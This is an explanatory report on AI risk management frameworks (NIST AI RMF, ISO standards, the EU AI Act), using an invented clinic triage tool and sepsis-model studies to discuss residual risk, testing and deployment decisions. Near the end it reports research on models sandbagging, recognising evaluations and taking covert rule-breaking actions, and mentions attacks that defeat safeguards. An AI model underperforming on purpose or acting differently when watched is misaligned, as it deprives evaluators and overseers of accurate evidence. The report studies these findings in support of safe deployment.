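# Risk management frameworks for AI deployment: residual risk, risk responses and deactivation

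## What AI risk management frameworks are and where they come from

An AI risk management framework is a set of procedures that an organisation follows to decide whether to deploy an AI system, what to do about the harm it could cause, and when to review it or switch it off. Governments, standards bodies and companies have all written them. Some are voluntary guidance, such as the framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023. Others have legal force. The European Union's AI Act will require a risk management process for the systems it classes as high-risk, and separate rules bind US federal agencies. The companies that build the most capable models also publish their own frontier safety frameworks.

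Much of the vocabulary of AI risk management is older than AI and comes from insurance, engineering, banking and product safety. NIST's guidance, for example, refers readers to the Federal Reserve's 2011 advice to banks on managing the risk of their models.

### Risk and the four responses

Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. If a shop has stone steps at the door, for example, the risk in icy weather depends on how likely a customer is to slip and fall and how bad the injury would be. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the online Playbook that accompanies its framework, defines risk in nearly the same way, but counts good consequences as well as bad ones.

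Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. For example, a customer could still slip on a shop's icy steps after the shopkeeper has salted them. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation says it is prepared to bear to achieve its aims. The shopkeeper might open in a light frost but not in freezing rain. NIST says that the law, industry practice and the organisation's values all influence this choice, so two careful shopkeepers could choose differently.

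A risk response is what the organisation does about a risk it has identified. There are four:

- Mitigating means making the harm less likely or less severe. The shopkeeper salts the steps.
- Avoiding means giving up the activity that creates the risk. The shopkeeper closes the steps and lets customers in by the level back door.
- Transferring means arranging for someone else to bear the cost. The shopkeeper buys liability insurance.
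- Accepting means carrying the risk knowingly and doing nothing more about it. The shopkeeper looks at a dry, shallow step and leaves it alone.

The word "knowingly" matters. A shopkeeper who never noticed the ice has not accepted anything.

### The common cycle

Standards divide risk management into different stages, but the main ones recur. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring, record-keeping and communication taking place alongside. Most people would call identification, analysis and evaluation together "risk assessment", so the cycle can be simplified to establishing context, assessing risks, responding to them, and then monitoring and reviewing.

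An invented example shows what each step involves. A clinic is thinking of buying a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency.

To establish the context, the staff write down what the tool is for, who sends the messages, who will act on the ranking, and how much delay to an urgent message the clinic could tolerate. They set this limit before seeing any test results because afterwards they could choose one that the tool already meets. To assess the risk, they list what could go wrong, estimate how often each problem would occur and how much harm it would do, and compare the estimates with the limit. Then they choose among the four responses. Once the tool is in use, they monitor its performance and review their earlier decisions when something changes, such as when the clinic starts taking messages about children.

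The first step is harder for a general-purpose model than for the clinic's tool because the model isn't limited to one job. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, because their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models arrived. The same review found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If an organisation hasn't listed a risk, it won't estimate or respond to that risk in later stages.

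### The NIST framework

Congress ordered the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST drafted it in public, with a formal request for information, three workshops, and rounds of comment on a concept paper and two drafts (NIST, *Executive Summary*, 2023). It published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector.

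The practical part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the Core, which has four functions divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should be able to demonstrate. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains the full list. The table below lists the outcomes most relevant to deployment.

| Function | What it produces | Outcomes that matter for deployment |
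| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Policies, assigned responsibilities and a culture of attending to risk | An inventory of AI systems; executives who take responsibility for deployment decisions; a procedure for decommissioning |
| Map | Enough knowledge of the context for a first go/no-go decision | A record of intended purposes, of the system's knowledge limits, of risk tolerances, and of the likelihood and size of each impact |
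| Measure | Documented test results, with their uncertainty | Tests in conditions similar to those of deployment; a list of the risks that nobody can or will measure; a comparison of residual risk with tolerance |
| Manage | A decision to proceed or stop, and a plan for each high-priority risk | A chosen response; a record of residual risks; the means, and the people, to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use |

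Govern runs through the other three functions. After setting it up, most users would start with Map and go on to Measure or Manage, but NIST allows any order and says the list is not a checklist. A single pass in the printed order would not satisfy Measure 2.6, which calls for evidence that a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after the organisation has responded to the original risk, and those responses belong to Manage, which is listed after Measure. An organisation that went through the functions only once would be comparing its tolerance with the original risk, so it has to measure again after responding and before deciding.

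NIST does not set a numerical risk tolerance. The Playbook directs organisations to follow any tolerance set by regulation or professional standards, and to set their own where none exists. Two organisations can therefore both follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. This flexibility lets organisations as different as a hospital and a shipping firm use the framework, but it also means that readers learn little about how much risk a company will accept from its statement that it follows the NIST AI RMF.

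Version 1.0 is still the published version, and NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By early December 2026 NIST had not released a revised text. It plans to update the Playbook once the framework is finished. The third category of the Core's Govern function is the part of the Core most likely to change, because its heading includes diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not cover risk responses, residual risk or deactivation, although a revision could go further than the plan requires.

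In the meantime, NIST has supplemented the existing text. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. The page also lists an April 2026 concept note for a similar profile on critical infrastructure.

Newer federal documents also call the technology "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. The framework has kept its title, even on NIST's entry page for its AI work, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

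### Two traditions

The frameworks draw on two bodies of practice that mean different things by "risk".

ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that covers every kind of activity, sets out the general approach of the organisational tradition. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. That effect can be good or bad. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly issued two standards that apply this approach to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around that process, including policy, staff roles, risk assessment, internal audit and review by senior managers.

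NIST compared its AI Risk Management Framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in a table of correspondences. The table matches the four risk responses in Manage 1.3 to a clause on "AI risk treatment", and the record of intended purposes in Map 1.1 to a clause on "AI system impact assessment". The match is looser for decommissioning, which has a separate outcome in the NIST framework. The nearest equivalent NIST found in the ISO draft was a general control on operation and monitoring.

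A recent draft from another part of NIST is written purely from the organisation's point of view. It covers the risks that information technology, including AI, poses to a whole enterprise. According to NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks.

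The product-safety tradition starts from the people who might get hurt. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the people who write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Standards for particular products, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, take a similar approach, as does EU product law. The AI Act belongs mainly to this tradition, though it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety. The draft European standard prEN 18228 is meant to turn the Act's risk management duty into a working procedure.

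Insurance shows the difference. In an invented example, a customer falls in one winter out of ten if the shopkeeper doesn't use salt, and each fall costs the shop $20,000 in compensation. The average cost is $2,000 a winter, but nine winters out of ten cost nothing and the other might close the business. An insurer offers to pay every claim for $2,200 a winter, and the shopkeeper agrees.

Under the ISO 31000 definition, the risk from falls has almost gone, because the shop now pays a fixed bill instead of facing an uncertain loss, though it pays a little more on average. Under the Guide 51 definition, the risk is unchanged, since a customer still falls in one winter out of ten and still breaks a hip. Salt that cut the rate of falls to one winter in forty would lower the risk under both definitions.

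Ziosi and colleagues make the same distinction. Writing about safety, they exclude transfer and acceptance from what they call risk mitigation because neither reduces harm in itself. Avoidance does reduce harm, since people can't slip on steps they don't use. Product safety still uses acceptance, but only to mark the point at which risk reduction may stop, whereas an organisation following ISO 31000 may accept a risk instead of reducing it.

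The NIST framework draws on both traditions. It covers harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation, but it lists transferring a risk alongside mitigating it without ranking them. A clinic could therefore insure itself against claims over delayed messages, record the risk as one it has responded to, and leave its patients as exposed as before. When a document reports that an organisation has "addressed" a risk, it is worth checking whether the risk fell for the people who could be harmed or only for the organisation.

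### What "residual risk" means

NIST also gives inconsistent definitions of residual risk, on which the deployment decision depends. The opening part of the framework adopts the ISO vocabulary's definition, the risk remaining after treatment, and Measure 2.6 is most naturally read the same way. Manage 1.4, which concerns what buyers and end users of a system need to know, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The Playbook's commentary on Manage 1.4 defines residual risks as those an organisation has chosen to accept or transfer.

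These definitions can produce different records. Suppose the clinic has found three risks in its message-sorting tool. The tool may rank an urgent message too low, so nurses reread everything it places near the bottom. Messages may leak, so the contract requires the vendor to pay for a breach. The tool may go down for an hour, and the clinic accepts that risk.

If residual risk means whatever remains after treatment, the clinic records three items: the urgent message that both the tool and the nurses miss, the leak and the outage. If it means risks accepted or transferred, the clinic records only the leak and the outage, unless someone counts the nurses' rereading as the "minimal mitigation" that the Playbook also recommends noting. "Unmitigated" may cover only the risks that nobody has mitigated, or also whatever part of a risk remains after mitigation. "Sum" is also hard to apply, because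 a delayed diagnosis and an hour's outage have no common unit.

The risk most likely to injure a patient can be left out of the record. The rest of this report therefore uses "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains after an organisation has applied measures to reduce it, whether the organisation accepts that risk or passes its cost to someone else.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The dates are now:

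- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys.

The legislators' stated reason was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products.

The postponement covers only part of the Act. The dates did not change for the rules on general-purpose models or for most of the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

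The later dates also mean that more systems may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when these requirements take effect must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can keep selling it without the risk management process required of a competitor that launches in January 2028. For systems intended for public authorities, providers (who develop them or put them on the market) and deployers (who use them in their own work) must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

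## Tying the deployment decision to context and test limits

A test result is evidence about one system doing one job under the conditions of the test. Before relying on it, an organisation has to write down the system's intended job and conditions of use, and check how closely the test matched them. In the NIST framework, the Map function produces this record and the Measure function produces the test evidence.

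A deployment decision should specify more than a product's name. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) argues that organisations should approve a use at a stated scope, which includes how much the system may do alone, who checks it, how many cases it handles and whom it affects. In the paper's hypothetical example, a customer refund system could recommend refunds to staff, pay each one after someone approves it, or pay refunds by itself up to a cap. The business idea is the same in all three cases, but a bad recommendation wastes a moment of someone's attention, while a bad automatic payment leaves the account before anyone checks it. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence from a trial in which people approved every refund never counts towards letting the system pay by itself.

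### Writing the record

The record begins with the purpose, users, setting and assumptions (Map 1.1). NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on this function, also advises organisations to note whether the system will support or replace a human decision, and whether a method without AI would do the job.

The invented clinic might write that its tool ranks patients' messages so that its users, the nurses on the message desk, read the most urgent first. The messages come through the clinic's website from adult patients or relatives writing for them. The clinic assumes that a nurse will read every message the same day, whatever its rank, and that people with an emergency will call an ambulance instead of writing. Either assumption could be false, and staff can check them later only if someone has written them down. The alternative without AI is to read messages in order of arrival, which also gives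 the clinic a baseline for the tool.

The next step is to set a risk tolerance (Map 1.5). NIST suggests a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. The people setting this limit should listen to those with a stake in the system, but their decision should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests. At the clinic, that would rule out leaving the limit to the manager who negotiated the purchase. The limit also has to be something a test can measure, such as a maximum number of urgent messages missed in a year, rather than a general principle like "We put patients first".

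Knowledge limits (Map 2.2) are gaps in the information available to a system. The clinic's tool reads only the text of the message, not yesterday's blood test, so it may rank "still feeling the same" as routine when a nurse with the patient's file open would call the patient. NIST recommends listing the other data and systems the tool depends on, along with the settings outside its intended use. It also warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, so a correct ranking can still lead to a bad decision.

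The application scope (Map 3.3) sets out where the organisation will use the system, which may be narrower than what the system can do. NIST reasons that a narrow scope is easier to map, measure and manage, and contrasts an open-ended chatbot talking to the public with a chatbot that follows a fixed path and answers from templates. The clinic could send messages about children, messages with photographs and messages in languages other than English straight to a nurse. Each exclusion gives up some of the benefit but removes a group of messages that the clinic would otherwise have to test.

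The last item is human oversight (Map 3.5). The clinic names the nurses who may move a message up the list and the senior nurse who may stop using the tool. For high-stakes systems, NIST considers it vital to evaluate the oversight itself before deployment and retest it after any extensive change. A nurse who has seen hundreds of correct rankings may skim the bottom of the list at the end of a shift, which a test of the tool alone would not reveal.

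### The first go/no-go decision

The clinic can use the completed record to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. It has no test results of its own yet, so a decision to go ahead means only that the tool is worth testing.

The organisation could already have good reasons to stop. For example, the vendor may refuse to describe the messages it used to build the tool, the nurses may find they can read a whole day's messages in half an hour, or nobody may be free to oversee the rankings. NIST also says an organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult, but does not require one.

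### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

NIST leaves the description of a system's purpose largely to the organisation. Under the EU AI Act, the provider's description helps determine whether the system is high-risk and what the provider must show about it.

The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of that intention includes instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

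"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Under the draft, a provider must show that the overall residual risk is acceptable for foreseeable misuse as well as for the intended purpose.

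Some of the possible uses of the clinic's tool show where the lines fall:

| Use of the invented tool | How the Act's terms would apply |
| --- | --- |
| Nurses read every message, starting with the highest ranked | Intended purpose |
| On a busy day, nurses read the top half and leave the rest until morning | Foreseeable misuse, probably unintentional |
| Patients learn which words move a message up and use them for routine requests | Foreseeable misuse, intentional |
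| Someone uses the tool to rank job applications | Outside the purpose, and hard to foresee for a tool that sorts medical messages |

A provider can narrow a system's intended purpose by rewriting its description, but that cannot remove foreseeable misuse. If anything, a narrower purpose leaves more uses outside it. A vendor that writes "nurses must read all messages the same day" still has to consider what happens when nurses don't read them all that day.

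The European Commission's draft guidelines would also limit how far a provider can narrow a system's intended purpose in its documents. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

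A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities, with examples. Until they appear, a deployer's safest evidence is its own record of what it uses the system for and what it forbids staff to do with it.

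### What testing has to add

Testing has to support the record's claims about how the system will behave. The *Measure* chapter of NIST's Playbook gives suggestions for each of the test outcomes below.

Tests should take place in conditions like those of deployment (Measure 2.3). NIST also recommends testing in conditions that have not been optimised for the system, and recording every difference between the test and deployment settings. The clinic could have the tool rank each message for a month without showing the nurses the rankings. The nurses would work as usual, and a doctor would later compare the rankings with how the nurses handled the messages. This would test the tool on the clinic's own messages, but the clinic would need a supervised trial to learn how nurses behave once they can see the rankings.

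Measure 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far the results generalise. Validity depends partly on whether the test measures the right thing, which statisticians call construct validity. Suppose the vendor labelled a message "urgent" whenever a nurse had answered it within an hour. Nurses may answer quickly because a patient is very ill, but also because the patient writes every day or the question is easy. A tool could then score perfectly by predicting which messages nurses answer quickly, and still be poor at recognising illness.

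Under Measure 2.6, the organisation compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance and checks that the system can fail safely. If the clinic's tool receives a blank message or one in a language it cannot handle, it should pass the message to a nurse instead of ranking it last. If the tool goes down, the list should return to order of arrival. NIST recommends testing a system beyond its known limits, recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and recording the range of conditions in which it has failed safely.

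Finally, the organisation lists the risks it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1), with a reason for each. Before deployment, the clinic cannot know whether patients will stop phoning about serious symptoms because they trust the website to notice them, or whether nurses will become worse at judging urgency after a year of ready-made rankings. If the clinic leaves these risks out, whoever signs the decision may assume they are zero. NIST also suggests recording the metrics that the organisation considered and did not use, which makes it harder to select only those that make the system look good.

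### How much a clean test supports

The hypothetical clinic receives 50,000 urgent messages a year and many more routine ones. Before the sale, the vendor tested the tool on 3,000 messages that doctors had judged urgent. The tool missed none of them, meaning that it ranked none as routine.

The best single estimate of the miss rate is therefore zero, but the true rate could be higher. A tool that misses one urgent message in 10,000 would probably get through a test of 3,000 without missing any. It is more useful to work out how high the true rate could be before a test with no misses became surprising.

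Call the true miss rate *p*. The chance that the tool gets any one message right is 1 − *p*. If the test messages are independent of one another, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a result counts as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

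Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation then becomes *n* × *p* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statisticians' rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate after 3,000 clean cases is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With 50,000 urgent messages a year, that is up to 50 missed messages.

| True miss rate | Average number missed per year | Chance of a clean test on 3,000 cases |
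| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 5 | 74% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 55% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.2% |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a test like this would come out clean at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what the clinic believed about the tool before the test. The figure of 50 missed messages a year is an average, so a tool exactly at the bound could easily miss 40 one year and 60 the next.

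The rule also shows how large a test has to be. If the clinic's limit were ten missed messages a year, the tool would need a miss rate of 0.02% or less, and showing this would take a test of 15,000 urgent cases (3/0.0002) with no misses. The clinic's 3,000 cases would be too few, even though the tool missed none of them. A single miss in the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, or 79 missed messages a year.

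Only urgent cases count towards *n*. If the vendor had tested a typical mix of 3,000 messages, 300 of them urgent, the bound would be 3/300, or 1%, which corresponds to up to 500 missed urgent messages a year. The vendor could still advertise "no urgent messages missed in 3,000 tests". The clinic also needs the false alarm rate, because a tool that labels every message as urgent would be useless even though it would miss no urgent messages.

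### When the test cases do not resemble real ones

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the messages the tool will receive. If they aren't, the formula still gives 0.1%, but that figure is no longer a valid upper bound on the clinic's miss rate.

Suppose relatives write 5,000 of the clinic's 50,000 urgent messages, but the vendor tested the tool only on messages from patients. Relatives describe symptoms second-hand, and the tool misses 2% of their urgent messages. That alone is 100 missed messages a year, twice the supposed maximum. The vendor could test another 30,000 messages from patients without finding the problem, and the bound would fall to about 0.01%, making it even more misleading.

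Including relatives in proportion to their numbers would help only somewhat, because they would have written about 300 of the 3,000 test messages. If the system missed none of those 300, the result would support an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate for that group, or up to 50 missed messages among the relatives' 5,000. Testing each group separately, as NIST recommends, therefore takes many more cases than measuring the average miss rate across all groups. The alternative is to exclude relatives' messages from the system's scope and send them straight to a nurse.

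Test cases also may not be independent. If the vendor produced its 3,000 messages by rewording each of 300 originals ten times, the test may provide little more information than the 300 originals would. If engineers adjusted the tool after seeing its mistakes on the same messages, a clean result shows mainly that they corrected those mistakes.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A well-known hospital model for sepsis shows how much a developer's figures can differ from results elsewhere. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient's life. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model to score a patient's risk of sepsis from data in their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

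Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

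One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

A hospital also has to choose the score that sets off an alert. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It still raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The alerts could have helped most in the 183 cases the model caught where clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, which made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

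The study covered one hospital system, so its figures are not a general miss rate for the model. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (2023), Lyons, Hofford, Yu and colleagues found that performance varied across nine hospitals in one network. It tended to be worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. A hospital therefore could not safely rely on test results even from another hospital in the same network.

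In 2022 Epic released a reworked version of its sepsis model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, STAT, 2022) reports that the company changed the definition of sepsis onset and the data the model used, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it clinically. In NIST's terms, Epic had narrowed the conditions under which it claimed the model would work.

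*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, examined the timing of the original model's warnings in about 77,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.62 when the study counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When it counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect a serious infection, so the model may partly have been picking up their suspicions from the record. This is a problem of construct validity, like the one with the clinic's "urgent" labels. A model can predict a diagnosis well in testing even if its warnings come too late to help.

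Some of the evidence is positive. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial in one emergency department. Staff who saw the Epic alerts, with pharmacists helping to respond, gave antibiotics sooner than staff treating the comparison group. The trial tested the alert together with the people acting on it, so it is more relevant to a hospital's decision than an AUC. But the result applies to an emergency department with pharmacists ready to respond, and a hospital without them would have to run its own test.

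### The decision to proceed

After receiving the test results, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it (Manage 1.1). NIST describes the standard practice as formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits and asking whether AI is the right solution.

The upper bound of 50 missed messages covers the tool alone, before any nurse rereads the low-ranked messages, so it is not yet the residual risk that the clinic must compare with its limit. The clinic also needs to know how well it does without the tool. If nurses reading in order of arrival already leave 200 urgent messages until the next day, the tool could be a large improvement and still exceed the limit. The clinic would then have to decide whether its limit was unrealistic or whether neither method was good enough. Since it has already seen the results, it should record any change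 to the limit and the reason for it.

A company can also approve a deployment at a smaller scope than the vendor proposed. Expected losses grow with volume even when the error rate stays the same. Srivastava works through an invented refund system in which 1% of attempted refunds are unsafe, each unsafe refund costs $200, and the company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 refunds a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000, which is within the limit even without human review. At 1,644 a day, it is about $1.2 million, so reviewers would have to stop 75% of the unsafe refunds. The planned 600 reviews a day, each with an 85% chance of spotting an unsafe refund, would stop only 31%. A successful pilot would have shown that the risk was acceptable at 300 refunds a day, but not at 1,644.

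The decision should therefore state the approved volume, population and level of human checking. If the clinic's tool spread to sister clinics with another 150,000 urgent messages a year, the same 0.1% bound would mean up to 200 missed messages a year in total. The clinic would also have to show that the new patients resembled those in the test.

### General-purpose models and agents

This is harder with a general-purpose model because its provider cannot list all its uses in advance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, the wording of the request, the tools connected to it and the systems that use its output. They call the methods for anticipating misuse of such a model immature.

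This also undermines the statistics. The rule of three requires a random sample of future cases, and nobody can sample from uses that customers haven't invented yet. A deployer can still apply part of the method by choosing one use and testing the model on it. For example, a clinic that builds its message tool on a general-purpose model can collect 3,000 urgent messages for a test, but it would have to repeat the test if the provider changed the underlying model.

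Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a payment system, are harder to test. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake and the mistakes are independent, a 50-step task has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. An agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, so two runs of the same task can soon diverge. Testers would have to sample whole tasks, which are slower and more expensive to run than single messages.

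Tests may also miss some of what a model can do. Unlike the clinic, which wants evidence that a tool makes few mistakes, a developer worried about dangerous uses wants evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model's failure at a task is weak evidence of that, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or an extra tool. Some developers allow for this with safety margins.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Prompting did not consistently restore the hidden abilities, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher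 score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because the researchers built the sandbagging into the models, the experiment shows how hard it is to detect, but not how often it arises on its own.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. This shows that models can recognise tests, which would do no harm if they behaved the same way in both settings.

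*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that models do not always behave the same way in tests as in deployment. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the team found that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

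If the clinic tested its tool on the wrong messages, it can correct the mismatch between test and deployment by choosing better ones. But if a model responds to signs that it is being tested, a larger test with the same signs only measures its behavior in tests more precisely. Using recorded requests from real customers removes some of those signs. To test an agent, though, the tester usually has to imitate the websites, colleagues and payment systems the agent would deal with, and if the imitation is unconvincing, the agent can recognize the test.

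## Mitigating a risk or avoiding it

An organisation rarely has the time or money to treat every risk at once. Under NIST's Manage 1.2, it prioritises them by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available.

Likelihood and impact can rank risks differently. Suppose the invented clinic expects its tool to rank 2,000 routine messages a year as urgent, to rank up to 50 urgent messages a year as routine, and to leak patients' messages once in 30 years. If the clinic considered only likelihood, it would put the false alarms first, although each takes a nurse only a minute. It might put the leak first if it considered only impact, because a leak would expose thousands of patients at once. Considering both, the clinic would probably start with the missed urgent messages, since a few of them each year could end in serious injury. The Playbook also gives priority to physical safety, along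 with legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to individuals, groups or society.

Under the third criterion, a clinic might sensibly fix a small risk first because the fix takes an afternoon. But Manage 1.2 joins its criteria with "or", so an organisation could also put a serious risk last because treating it is expensive. If the clinic records the seriousness of each risk separately from the cost of treating it, the person who signs the decision can at least see which serious risks were left untreated because of the budget.

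### The order of risk reduction

NIST does not specify which kind of mitigation to try first, but product safety guidance does. According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, sets a similar order for high-risk systems. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

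| Step | A general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen | The clinic's tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer design | The developer leaves the dangerous material out of the training data | The web form asks about specific symptoms, so the tool has more to go on |
| Protective measure | A filter checks each request and blocks the dangerous ones | A nurse rereads the messages that the tool ranked low |
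| Information and training | The terms of use forbid the purpose | The manual warns that the tool handles vague messages badly |

The measures are ordered by how many things have to go right each time. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot explain it, whoever asks. A filter has to recognise every dangerous request, including disguised ones. A warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it when busy and acts on it, and the clinic has to train each new nurse. For this reason, Article 9(5) requires providers to consider what knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have.

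The first step is less reliable for AI than for, say, a machine whose blade the designer has removed. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does less to remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous ability. This suppresses the ability in most situations, but determined users can restore it with clever prompts or further training. Later safeguards have weaknesses too. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models already in commercial use. Developers therefore have to test first-step measures like any others and cannot assume they are dependable.

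### When safeguards fail together

Having a nurse reread the clinic's low-ranked messages is a protective measure. If the tool's true miss rate is at the upper bound from the vendor's clean test, the tool misses 50 urgent messages a year. If the nurse catches 80% of those, the clinic still misses 10 a year.

But the clinic may have measured the 80% on the wrong messages. Suppose it gave the nurse a random sample of urgent messages and the nurse recognised 80% of them. What the clinic needs to know is how many the nurse recognises among the messages that the tool has already missed:

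P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(nurse misses, given that the tool missed).

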